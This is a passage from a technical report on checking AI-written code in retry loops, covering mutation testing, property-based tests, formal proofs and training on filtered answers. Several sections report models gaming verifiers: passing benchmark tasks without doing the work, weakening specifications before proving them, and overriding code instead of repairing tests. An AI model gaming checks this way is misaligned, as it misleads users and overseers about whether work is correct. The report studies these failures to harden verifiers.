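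No run used the same scores for both loops, so we can't isolate the effect of separating the scores, and some of the rewrites might explain the drop. One rewrite added a reminder to every coding prompt that a private data set would decide the score, so general solutions were preferable. Another added a rule against picking lucky high scorers, but when the researchers replayed the rule over later runs, it had never changed a choice. The outer loop also used the private scores to judge 99 rewrites. The final measurement came from tasks outside both loops, so the result is still informative.

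### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures a test suite before anyone relies on it, whereas hidden tests can reveal that a visible suite is weak only after a program has passed it. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

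Consider a function that charges 5 for delivery, or nothing for orders of 50 or more:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Two tests check that an order of 20 costs 5 and that an order of 80 is free. A tool might produce these six mutants:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | Killed by both tests |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Killed by the order of 80 |
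| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Killed by the order of 20 |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives |
| `50` becomes `51` | Survives |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 49` | Survives |

If totals are always whole numbers, the last mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it. A fair score leaves out such mutants, which are called equivalent. Without it, the suite has killed three of five mutants, or 60 percent. The other two survivors both charge the wrong fee for an order of exactly 50. Adding a test for that order kills them both and raises the score to 100 percent.

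One minus the mutation score is the suite's false-accept rate on the mutants. It equals the loop's false-accept rate, α, only if the model's mistakes resemble the mutants, and many don't. If the specification also gives members free delivery and the program ignores membership, no small change to the lines above would recreate that mistake, so the suite scores 100 percent and still accepts the wrong program.

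The usefulness of mutation testing also depends on which program is mutated. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 methods from large Java projects, each available in a buggy and a fixed version. When the models worked from correct code, mutation scores helped indicate which models' tests would catch real bugs, as did some measures of code coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). When the code might already contain the bug, code coverage became unreliable and mutation testing did not apply, because it requires a suite that passes on the original program, and a suite that exposes the bug does not pass.

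A team should compute a test suite's mutation score on a trusted reference program before the retry loop starts. Mutating the model's latest attempt, which may be wrong, would give higher scores to tests that confirm whatever the attempt does, including its bugs.

### What "Bounded Loops" found when it mutated its own checks

Bhardwaj and colleagues used mutation testing on their own checks. They took code, contracts and ledgers that loops in their 69-loop catalogue had completed correctly, then damaged the files to test whether the checks caught it.

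By their account, a missing artefact could satisfy each of the 47 defective checks they found. One check required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so deleting every transaction was the easiest way to pass. The repair was to require that all the original transactions still exist. Another check searched for invented legal citations using a pattern built from a list of known law reports. It missed citations to reports that weren't on the list, so it passed a made-up case.

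Their breakdown of the 47 cases is more mixed than the description. In 34 cases the check accepted something defective, 14 of them after a partial repair. In two the check rejected good work, and in the other 11 it reported a bad file as a fault in the checker.

The repaired checks rejected all 209 damaged files. Three mechanical rules produced 171 of these by emptying a file, filling it with blanks or replacing it with filler text. AI agents wrote the other 38 after reading each loop's purpose but not its check. The agents created damage that the mechanical rules could not, such as a required heading followed by text that cancels the obligation. Before the repairs, the agents had exposed 16 defects, four of them in a loop that the mechanical rules could not test.

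The later rate of 23.3 percent came from files altered by new rules, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. For example, a contract kept its headings but lost its clauses, and a program kept its functions but they did nothing. The frozen checks accepted 14 of 60 such files (95 percent interval, 14 to 35 percent). Three of the 14 acceptances came from checks with the same flaw that the team had already repaired in a fourth.

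The team had used the first set of mutants to repair the checks, so the first result shows only that those mutants could find no remaining weaknesses. More mutants of the same kind would have kept the rate at zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the later figure is specific to their checks and that others should take the method from the work instead. Neither figure is based on mistakes a model makes while attempting the task.

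Labelling the mutants also needed care. The new rules first seemed to produce 21 false acceptances out of 67, but seven of those files were not defective. One loop required test code to contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying every function had removed them, so the check was right to accept the result. Automatically discarding every accepted mutant as "equivalent" would make the measured false-accept rate zero, however bad the check is.

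### Property-based testing

An ordinary unit test gives one input and one expected output. A property-based test checks a property, a rule that must hold for every valid input, such as "the output of a sorting function is in order". An input generator, which is ordinary code and not the language model, draws random valid inputs, and an oracle checks the rule on each result. Hypothesis, a widely used Python tool, draws 100 inputs per test by default. If one fails, Hypothesis shrinks it, trying smaller versions until it has a short example that still fails.

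Here is a sorting function with a bug:

```
def sort_list(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

A sorting function that first converts the list to a set drops duplicates, but it can still pass three reasonable example tests, which expect 3, 1, 2 to become 1, 2, 3, the list 9, −4, 7 to become −4, 7, 9, and an empty list to stay empty. It also satisfies the property that the output is in order. It fails a second property, that the output contains every element of the input the same number of times, as soon as a random list repeats a number. A property-based testing tool might find the failure with a list such as 12, −7, 40, 12 and shrink it to something like 0, 0.

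*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a function that drops elements can still pass a sorting test that checks only the order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass too.

The choice of random inputs matters as much as the rule. Suppose each random list has ten numbers between 0 and 99. About 37 percent of such lists contain a duplicate, so 100 lists are almost certain to expose the bug. If the numbers range up to a billion, the chance that any of 100 lists contains a duplicate is about 1 in 200,000.

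Random inputs are also hard to game. SpecBench's lookup-table "compiler" would fail on any program not in its table, and code that special-cases one test input fails on other inputs. An agent could still try to detect that a test is running.

The drawback of property-based checks is that someone has to write the properties. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, cites Vikram and colleagues' finding that properties written by language models were often false or trivial, such as "the function returns the right type". Naziri and colleagues summarise two later tools. Proptest-AI prompts a model to write properties based on a function's documentation. In its best configuration, with GPT-4, 42 percent of the resulting tests ran and passed on the library they tested. Agentic-PBT uses a coding agent, which runs its tests and revises those it judges to be false alarms. Using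 Claude Opus 4.1, it examined 933 Python modules and reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers reviewed 50 of the more highly ranked reports and judged 28 to be real.

In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested both tools with newer models on ten programs, including databases, compilers and an operating system's task scheduler. They filed 180 bug reports from Agentic-PBT's tests. Others had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, the programs' maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. In 78 percent of the tests, the property being checked was stated in the documentation. On the compilers, specialist crash-finding tools found more crashes than Agentic-PBT, but most of the bugs Agentic-PBT found were wrong results, which crash detectors miss.

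These results show that models can now write properties that find real bugs in mature software. They don't give a false-accept rate for a retry loop, because nobody used the tests to judge code a model had just written. False alarms would also do more harm in a loop. If 22 of 50 reported bugs are not real, a person can ignore those 22, but a loop would reject correct code because of them and might push the model to break it.

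### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Many coding agents write their own tests, which helps only if the tests catch the agent's mistakes. A model that misreads the specification is likely to misread it again when it writes the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, after the software researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson, because code and tests based on the same interpretation are wrong on the same inputs.

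Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote before the code with tests they wrote after it. They had five models each write ten solutions to tasks from three collections of Python exercises. From the faulty programs that passed at least half of the collection's own tests, they chose the one hardest to catch for each task. Tests written before the code caught 25 percent of these faults, and tests written after the faulty code caught 14 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

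Even 25 percent is low, partly because the researchers chose difficult faults. If a model's wrong answers on the 13 percent task all had faults like these, tests written after the code would have an α of 86 percent, and passing them would raise the chance that an answer is correct from 13 to 15 percent. Passing tests written first would raise it to 17 percent. Both figures assume that the tests never reject correct code.

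Other studies support this. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown buggy code wrote many tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour. Only 3 percent of their tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and written descriptions of the intended behaviour. Their test suites still caught at most about 30 percent of faults. Since the models had the right inputs, they must have struggled to state the right outputs.

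Generated tests are also often broken. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only 40 to 50 percent of them were usable. When a test failed to compile or run, the models sometimes wrote new classes that overrode existing code instead of repairing the test. In a retry loop, that would change the program under test.

Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't inherit the first agent's interpretation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* warns that this can happen if the second agent reads the first one's code, explanation or tests. Two copies of one model may also share mistakes from their training even when neither sees the other's work. The paper leaves it to experiments to determine whether separate contexts are enough or a different model is necessary. Writing the tests first, from the specification alone, takes little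 effort and measurably helped in Konstantinou and colleagues' study.

### Stacking several checks

A loop can catch more wrong answers by requiring each answer to pass several checks. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each check accepts every correct answer and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the checks err independently, 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of wrong answers pass five checks, and 99.8 percent of the answers that pass all five are correct.

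Han calculated what happens when the checks tend to miss the same errors. His model gives each wrong answer its own chance of fooling a check, so some are easy to catch and a few fool nearly every check. The average chance is still 30 percent, but the correlation between two checks' verdicts on wrong answers is 0.3. The table uses his formula.

| Check | Wrong answers reaching it that it accepts | Precision after it | Precision if checks were independent |
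|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2nd | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3rd | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5th | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10th | 86% | 98.2% | 99.999% |

After five checks, 4.7 percent of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24 percent predicted by assuming the checks are independent. Each check removes the wrong answers that are easiest to catch, so those that remain are harder for the next check to catch. Retry loops have the same effect on tasks, since repeated failures leave the hardest ones behind, and the mathematics is nearly identical. The share of wrong answers that survive k checks falls as a power of k rather than exponentially.

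If some wrong answers pass every check of a given kind, adding more checks of that kind can raise precision only up to a limit. If 10 percent of wrong answers pass them all and half of all generated answers are correct, precision can't exceed 91 percent.

Extra checks can also do harm if they reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average. Precision rises to 79 percent with five checks, then falls to 62 percent with twenty, because few correct answers pass all twenty. By the odds rule, this decline would affect retry loops too, since the mix of answers a loop returns depends on the acceptance rates and not on the number of retries. Han suggests that loops escape the decline because they can replace a rejected answer with a new attempt.

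These results are calculations that Han tested on synthetic data. He had not yet measured the correlation between real checks, but he gives a simple way to do so. A team collects wrong answers from its own model, runs the checker twice on each, and compares the rate at which the two verdicts agree to the rate expected by chance. The method suits language-model judges, whose verdicts vary from run to run, but not deterministic test suites.

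A different kind of check can catch wrong answers that the first kind missed. In the earlier task, 13 percent of attempts are correct and the example tests accept a quarter of wrong answers. If a second set of example tests misses the same bugs, it accepts every wrong answer that passed the first set, and precision stays at 37 percent. If a property-based check instead accepts a quarter of wrong answers independently of the example tests, only 6 percent of wrong answers pass both, and precision rises to 71 percent. Real checks fall somewhere between these cases, since a subtle bug can escape both examples and properties.

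Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an answer must pass both a fixed check and a language-model judge, the combination can't accept more wrong answers than the fixed check alone, even if the judge is inaccurate or deceived. Precision can still fall. Suppose the judge approves 90 percent of the wrong answers that pass the tests but only 60 percent of the correct ones, perhaps because it penalizes an unusual style. On the 13 percent task, precision drops from 37 to 28 percent. A judge is worth adding only if it accepts a larger share of the correct answers that reach it than of the wrong ones.

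### Attacking the verifier on purpose

Mutation testing introduces bugs that resemble accidental mistakes, and property-based checks describe correct behaviour, but neither directly tests for ways an agent might cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without doing the work, and the models succeeded on 323 of them (16 percent).

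The researchers then automated the repairs with three agents. The first tries to pass the verifier dishonestly, the second changes the verifier to block whatever worked, and the third attempts the task honestly to confirm that a real solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the first agent fails or the budget runs out. Without the third agent, the second could stop all cheating by making the verifier reject everything. In one set of experiments, the researchers replaced the third agent with a single stored solution to save money, and the repairs blocked a legitimate technique that the stored solution did not use.

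The repairs worked better on KernelBench, where all the tasks share one verifier, than on Terminal Bench, where tasks have little testing code in common. The success rate of known tricks fell from 62 percent to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50 to 39 percent on Terminal Bench. Repairs made with a weaker model also worked against stronger ones. When a stronger model attacked without hints, its success rate fell from 76 percent to zero on KernelBench and from 39 to 17 percent on Terminal Bench.

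A team that uses one verifier for many tasks therefore gets more from each repair than a team with a different test suite for every task. The procedure finds only the ways of cheating that its attacker tries, and it does little to catch honest attempts that are almost right. For example, an attacker told to avoid doing the work is unlikely to write a delivery function that is wrong only for an order of exactly 50.

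## Do formal specifications and proof checkers remove false passes?

A formal proof has to hold for every input, so a proof checker would reject the delivery function that is wrong only for an order of exactly 50, if the written requirement gives the right fee for that order. Most remaining false passes come from requirements that don't match what the user wanted, or from differences between the program in the proof and the program that runs.

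### A specification for sorting

A formal specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to check proofs about it. In Lean, a programmer might state that a sorting function's output is in order, and then prove it:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that, for every input list, each number in the output is at most as large as the numbers after it. The proof, after the last `:=`, cites a library fact that an empty list is always in order. Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem is true, but the function is useless.

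A second requirement repairs the specification, as it did in the property-based test for sorting. In Lean it is `(mySort xs).Perm xs`, which means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. No valid proof of it exists for this function. Only one arrangement of a list of numbers is in order, so the two requirements determine the output. They don't limit the running time, so a program that tries every arrangement until it finds the right one would still pass.

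A Lean proof is a chain of steps, each of which applies a rule, an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or an earlier theorem. The kernel recomputes what each step establishes and accepts the proof only if the result matches the theorem. Models usually write proofs using tactics, commands that search for the steps automatically, but the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. Dafny and Verus, two other verification tools, use an automatic solver for most of the proof. This saves a lot of proof writing, but more software has to be free of bugs for the result to hold.

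The false-accept rate α, measured against the written statement, is therefore close to zero. The true-accept rate β can be low, because an attempt passes only with both a correct program and a complete proof. Rejections for incomplete proofs use up attempts but don't lower precision.

### How often models produce verified code

Success depends heavily on the verification language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models on several collections of vericoding tasks, which require generating code together with a proof.

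| Tasks | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 existing programs to verify in Dafny | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| VERINA tasks in Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| VERINA tasks in Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| FVAPPS, 4,006 programming problems in Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The models attempted the same tasks in Dafny and Verus, so the gap between the two results comes from the languages and from how well the models know them. The Lean figure comes from different problems, so it is harder to compare with the other two.

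*VERINA* (2025) also tests whether a model can write the specification itself, as does *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 Lean problems. In CLEVER, the model writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In the first evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems.

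A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. On the 78 problems whose references and other fixed parts were sound, Codex with GPT-5.4 proved a program correct for 72 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 for 70. The agents also had better tools and more time than the original systems, so stronger models account for only part of the improvement.

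Scores are much lower on harder problems. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 that writes specifications, programs and proofs in Dafny and translates the results into Rust. On 687 contest-style problems, 7.8 percent of its attempts succeeded from start to finish. The best published result on those problems was 5.5 percent, for GPT-5.5, although the two systems had different budgets.

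### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A specification can be too weak to rule out wrong programs. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

Sometimes the requirement is missing altogether. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that has a model write Dafny programs and converts them to Python. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the attempts, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that describes a correct result. The prompt put the expected outputs into checks that Dafny assumes while verifying and tests only when the program runs. Dafny had therefore proved properties such as termination, but not that the programs return the right answer. Vempaty and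 colleagues blame the headline number, since the earlier system works as designed.

Only 1.9 percent of accepted programs passed their stricter test, which requires a postcondition to refer to a definition in a separate specification file. That figure is harder to interpret, because a good postcondition written directly into the program would fail the test.

Their own system enforces that test on every program, yet 11.5 percent of its verified answers on one set of Rust problems and 14.8 percent on the contest-style set failed hidden tests. If the tests and the translation into Rust are sound, those answers satisfied specifications that did not capture the problem. EvilGenie found a similar rate for Claude Code, where 13 percent of answers that passed the visible tests failed closer checks. The tasks and models differ, but a proof against a specification that the model wrote for itself is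 not obviously safer than a decent test suite.

An assumption that nothing satisfies is harder to spot. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, describe a case from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The original step was deliberately wrong. It went from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. The translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specially trained translation model in the study made silent corrections of this kind, and the models best at translating true statements made them most.

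People make these mistakes too. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong references in 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 15 of the 80, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". The intended requirement was "if the input is valid, then the output is correct". The reference instead required that the input is valid and the output is correct, which fails on every invalid input, so no program can satisfy it.

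A requirement that nothing can satisfy makes the loop fail, but a weak one can let a wrong program pass. Claude Code proved a program correct against the flawed version on 34 of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or supporting definition. An earlier study that tried random inputs on the specifications alone had flagged 18 of the 161, so such checks also miss many faults.

### How faithful are specifications written by models?

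Sosso and colleagues judged Claude's specifications in two ways. Under the lenient method, the agent compared its own specification with the reference and decided whether its version was a defensible reading of the English description. It judged its specification valid for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8 percent), and the researchers inspected its judgements. The strict method required a proof that the specification was equivalent to the reference, and Claude succeeded on 65 of the 80 problems with sound references (81 percent).

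Both figures only approximate the faithfulness rate. In the lenient method the agent grades its own work, while the strict method rejects reasonable readings that differ from the reference, most often because they treat unusual inputs differently. Equivalence can also hold trivially. CLEVER's theorem holds if every program that meets either specification also meets the other, which is true whenever no program can meet either.

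CLEVER's problems are short exercises, and results are worse on harder material. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 percent of the time. They also cite a study in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written Verus specifications. A loop that uses one model to write the specification and another to approve it would therefore let some bad specifications through.

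### Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries

Instead of writing a specification, one can take it from an existing test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Fuzzing tools feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries using harnesses, small programs that pass each input to a library. A fuzzer could never try every input under 64 megabytes, but Claude proved that 239 of these harnesses exit normally on all of them, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

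OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Anthropic's proofs about existing software total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. The proof for a typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

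*Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, points out that a proof covers only the library calls that the harness makes. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, and most computers use other chips. They rely on an accurate mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and on Rocq being correct. They don't rely on the compiler being correct, because they are about the compiled code.

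The property is also narrow, since a decompression library that returned garbage without crashing would satisfy it. Claude could not substitute a useless program when it had to prove the property for existing library code, but it could change that code where it first patched a bug. As with GenProg's patches, deleting a faulty feature would also stop the crash, so a person still needs to read the patches. The project also had Claude prove a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

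Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove that the machine code of the main library for the Signal messaging protocol provides security properties such as authentication and forward secrecy, which protects past messages if a key later leaks. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

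### The program in the proof and the program that runs

Both projects work on compiled code. Many others translate a program into a formal language and prove properties of the translation, which may not match the program.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Raft, a protocol that lets servers agree on a shared log, as the database Etcd implements it. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such translations scored close to 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for matching the real code. Writing a formal model can still help to find bugs, because it requires stating the assumptions explicitly. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports the same limit from verifying parts of its Monad blockchain. The proofs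 caught faults in the design but could miss faults where the implementation had drifted from the proved model.

Running the original program and its translation on the same random inputs and comparing the results is an easy way to catch a bad translation. Fuzzing can also test the parts that a proof assumes are correct. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the Lean program itself had no memory errors. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes this result and notes that the runs found two bugs, both outside the part the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

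*Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker that is designed to run inside the Linux kernel and is itself proved sound. The paper reports fuzzing the checker with about 64 million altered inputs, none of which made it crash, hang or leak memory. This tested whether the compiled program behaves as the proof assumes, though it could not add to the proof itself.

### Retrying with a fixed statement

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the agent tries again. The odds rule supports this argument. If α is zero, every accepted answer satisfies the statement, however many attempts it took.

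Feedback is also safe, because the only way to fit an exact checker is to satisfy the statement. Lu shows this in a small experiment with Boolean programs and no language model. One search tried candidates in a fixed order, and the other skipped candidates ruled out by the verifier's counterexamples. In the largest setting, the first search needed 1,094 verifier calls on average and the second about 10. Both always returned the same program. Feedback to a language model does more than rule out candidates, so the model may return a different program, but still a correct one.

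A real checker may have undiscovered bugs, so α may not be exactly zero, and the e/Z bound applies. If one attempt in a billion exploits such a bug and one attempt in 100,000 passes, at most 1 accepted proof in 10,000 is bad. A second, independently written checker reduces this further, since a bad proof would have to pass both.

The specification matters far more. Suppose a team runs a retry loop on 1,000 hard tasks and never reviews the specifications, 10 percent of which are too weak. On every task, 1 percent of attempts are correct and proved. On the tasks with weak specifications, another 5 percent of attempts are wrong programs that satisfy the specification.

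| Retry budget | Correct answers | False passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 176 | 59 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 917 | 83 | 92% |

Precision rises with the retry budget, as it did on the list where half the tasks had strict tests. A pass on the first attempt is correct 67 percent of the time, and a pass on the hundredth is correct more than 99 percent of the time. However long the loop runs, it can return at most 100 false passes, one for each weak specification. When a model quickly proves something that ought to be hard, the specification is worth rechecking.

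That ceiling disappears if the loop can also rewrite the specification. Suppose that on one hard task, 0.1 percent of attempts prove the original statement and 2 percent weaken it and prove the weaker version. Every accepted proof is valid, but about 95 percent of the returned answers prove something the user did not ask for. If the edited statement stays in the file, later attempts start from it, just as they do when an agent has disabled the tests. The generator therefore should not be able to edit the stored statement, and the gate should compare the statement in the accepted file, along with every definition it uses, against the stored copy.

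If the statement is locked, agents need a way to report that it is wrong. Sosso and colleagues let their agents report that a task was impossible. During the proof stage, each agent reported that the reference was wrong in 39 to 44 cases, all of them among the 81 that the audit judged to be flawed. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, did as well as Claude here, although the audit's final verdicts had not used their reports. A person could use these reports to decide whether to change the specification.

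### What a person still has to read

A reviewer has to read the theorem statement, the definitions behind it, and any assumptions added to it, but not the proof. In the largest-number example, the theorem might require only that the result satisfies a definition called `MaxCorrect`. The theorem would look fine until the reviewer read the definition and found that it accepts any result of zero or more.

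Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing this trusted part was harder than producing the proofs. Its reviewers put each Lean theorem beside the English one from the original paper, which made mismatches easier to see. Testing the specification on known answers also helps. For example, a specification for the largest number in a list should accept 7 for the list 5, 3, 7 and reject 0. A proof that at least one program satisfies the specification rules out impossible requirements.

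The checking set-up also needs inspecting, though usually only once. A script may count an unfinished proof as a pass, or accept a proof that adds its own axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, about a Lean version of the proof, describes thorough precautions. The proof contains no unfinished steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matches the version already in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, and a second kernel checked the whole proof.

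The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is relatively easy to check because it fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. That is only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still a lot for a person to check.

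## How does training on passing answers change what the model tries first?

A team that runs retry loops on thousands of tasks collects thousands of passing answers, and it can train the model on them. Training makes similar answers more likely, so the model starts to write on its first attempt the kind of answer the loop used to find after hundreds of attempts. This applies to wrong answers that passed the check as well as to correct ones.

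### From tree search to filtered answers

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and used it to teach a neural network Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In each round, the network plays itself to produce positions, and a much slower search simulates thousands of games from each one to find a good move. The researchers then train the network to imitate the search's choices, and the improved network steers the next search towards promising moves. In one test, a search steered by a trained network won 97 percent of its games against an unsteered search. Doubling the unsteered search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56 percent. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, also trains on the results of its own search. The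 rules of such games determine who has won, so the selection step can't reward a false win.

Later procedures for language models replaced the search with sampling and a check. In the first, STaR, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write one piece of reasoning per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked again, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. Each round generated reasoning with the newest model but restarted training from the original one. The check covers only the final answer, and every question in one of their data sets has five options, so reasoning no better than a guess passes one time in five.

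In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and threw out those with a wrong answer or a miscalculation. If several solutions used the same list of equations, they kept one. They then trained a pre-trained model once on the kept solutions and the original human ones, a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about 5 were distinct.

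Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeat the cycle in *Beyond Human Data*, using a method called ReST-EM. As in STaR, every round samples from the latest model and retrains the base model. They drew 32 solutions for each MATH problem and 64 for each problem in APPS, a set of coding exercises with tests, and kept at most 10 passing solutions per problem. When they tried STaR's hints in early experiments, they got many more solutions with the right answer and wrong reasoning than without them.

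Deng, Tong and colleagues (*Beyond Rejection Sampling*, 2026) say that developers still often fine-tune models for mathematical reasoning on correct solutions alone. Their method also trains on some wrong solutions, each followed by a prompt to reflect and then a correct solution. Stroebl and colleagues warn that an imperfect verifier labels some wrong answers "correct" and lets them into data sets meant to contain only correct ones.

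### What happens on one prompt

If a team samples many answers to one prompt, keeps every pass, and fine-tunes the model on them, the training objective favors the distribution that gives the kept answers the highest average log-probability. That is the distribution they came from, which gives each passing answer the probability q(y) = p(y)/Z, just as a first-pass loop does. Singh and colleagues derive a more general version, in which q(y) is proportional to the answer's reward times its prior probability.

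The odds between any two passing answers therefore stay the same, as they do in the loop. On the very hard task from earlier, where 0.1 percent of attempts game the tests and 0.001 percent are genuine, the odds of gaming to genuine solutions are 100 to 1 both before and after training. But the chance of gaming on a single attempt rises from 0.1 percent to 66 percent because the model fails less often.

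A retry loop run on that prompt would return the same mix of answers as before, but after one attempt instead of an average of 662. The user would therefore lose the warning that hundreds of rejections gave.

With a limited sample, the odds stay the same only on average. A thousand attempts at the very hard task have about a 1 percent chance of including a genuine answer, so a model fitted to the passes will usually be trained on no genuine answers.

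The odds of gaming relative to genuine answers don't change on a single prompt, so any shift towards gaming has to come from how much each prompt counts in training or from what the model carries over from one prompt to another.

### How much each prompt counts

Take a training set of 90 easy prompts and 10 very hard ones. On the easy prompts, 22.1 percent of attempts pass. On the very hard ones, 0.151 percent do. The model games the tests in 0.1 percent of its attempts on both. The team draws 1,000 samples per prompt, which gives on average:

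| Answers kept per prompt | Answers in the training set | Gamed answers | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass | 19,905 | 100 | 0.5% |
| At most 10 | 915 | 14 | 1.5% |
| One | 98 | 5.6 | 5.7% |

Keeping every passing answer already makes gamed answers five times as common in the training data as in the model's own attempts, because the filter removes about 80,000 failures but none of the 100 gamed ones. Most of the training set is still genuine, because nearly all the passing answers come from easy prompts.

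Keeping one answer per prompt gives equal weight to every prompt with at least one passing answer. About eight of the ten very hard prompts have one, and about five of those eight supply a gamed answer. The chance that at least one of the eight supplies a genuine answer is only 5 percent.

Singh and colleagues capped the number of solutions per problem because easy problems would otherwise dominate the training set, and a model has most to learn from problems it seldom solves. The cap gives hard prompts more weight, but with ordinary tests these are also the prompts whose passes are least reliable. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers removes this risk.

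If the team keeps one passing answer per prompt, more sampling increases the share of gamed answers in the training set. With 10 samples per prompt, the share is about 0.6 percent, because the very hard prompts almost never pass. It rises to 1.5 percent with 100 samples and 5.7 percent with 1,000. If the team keeps every passing answer, the share stays at about 0.5 percent regardless of the number of samples.

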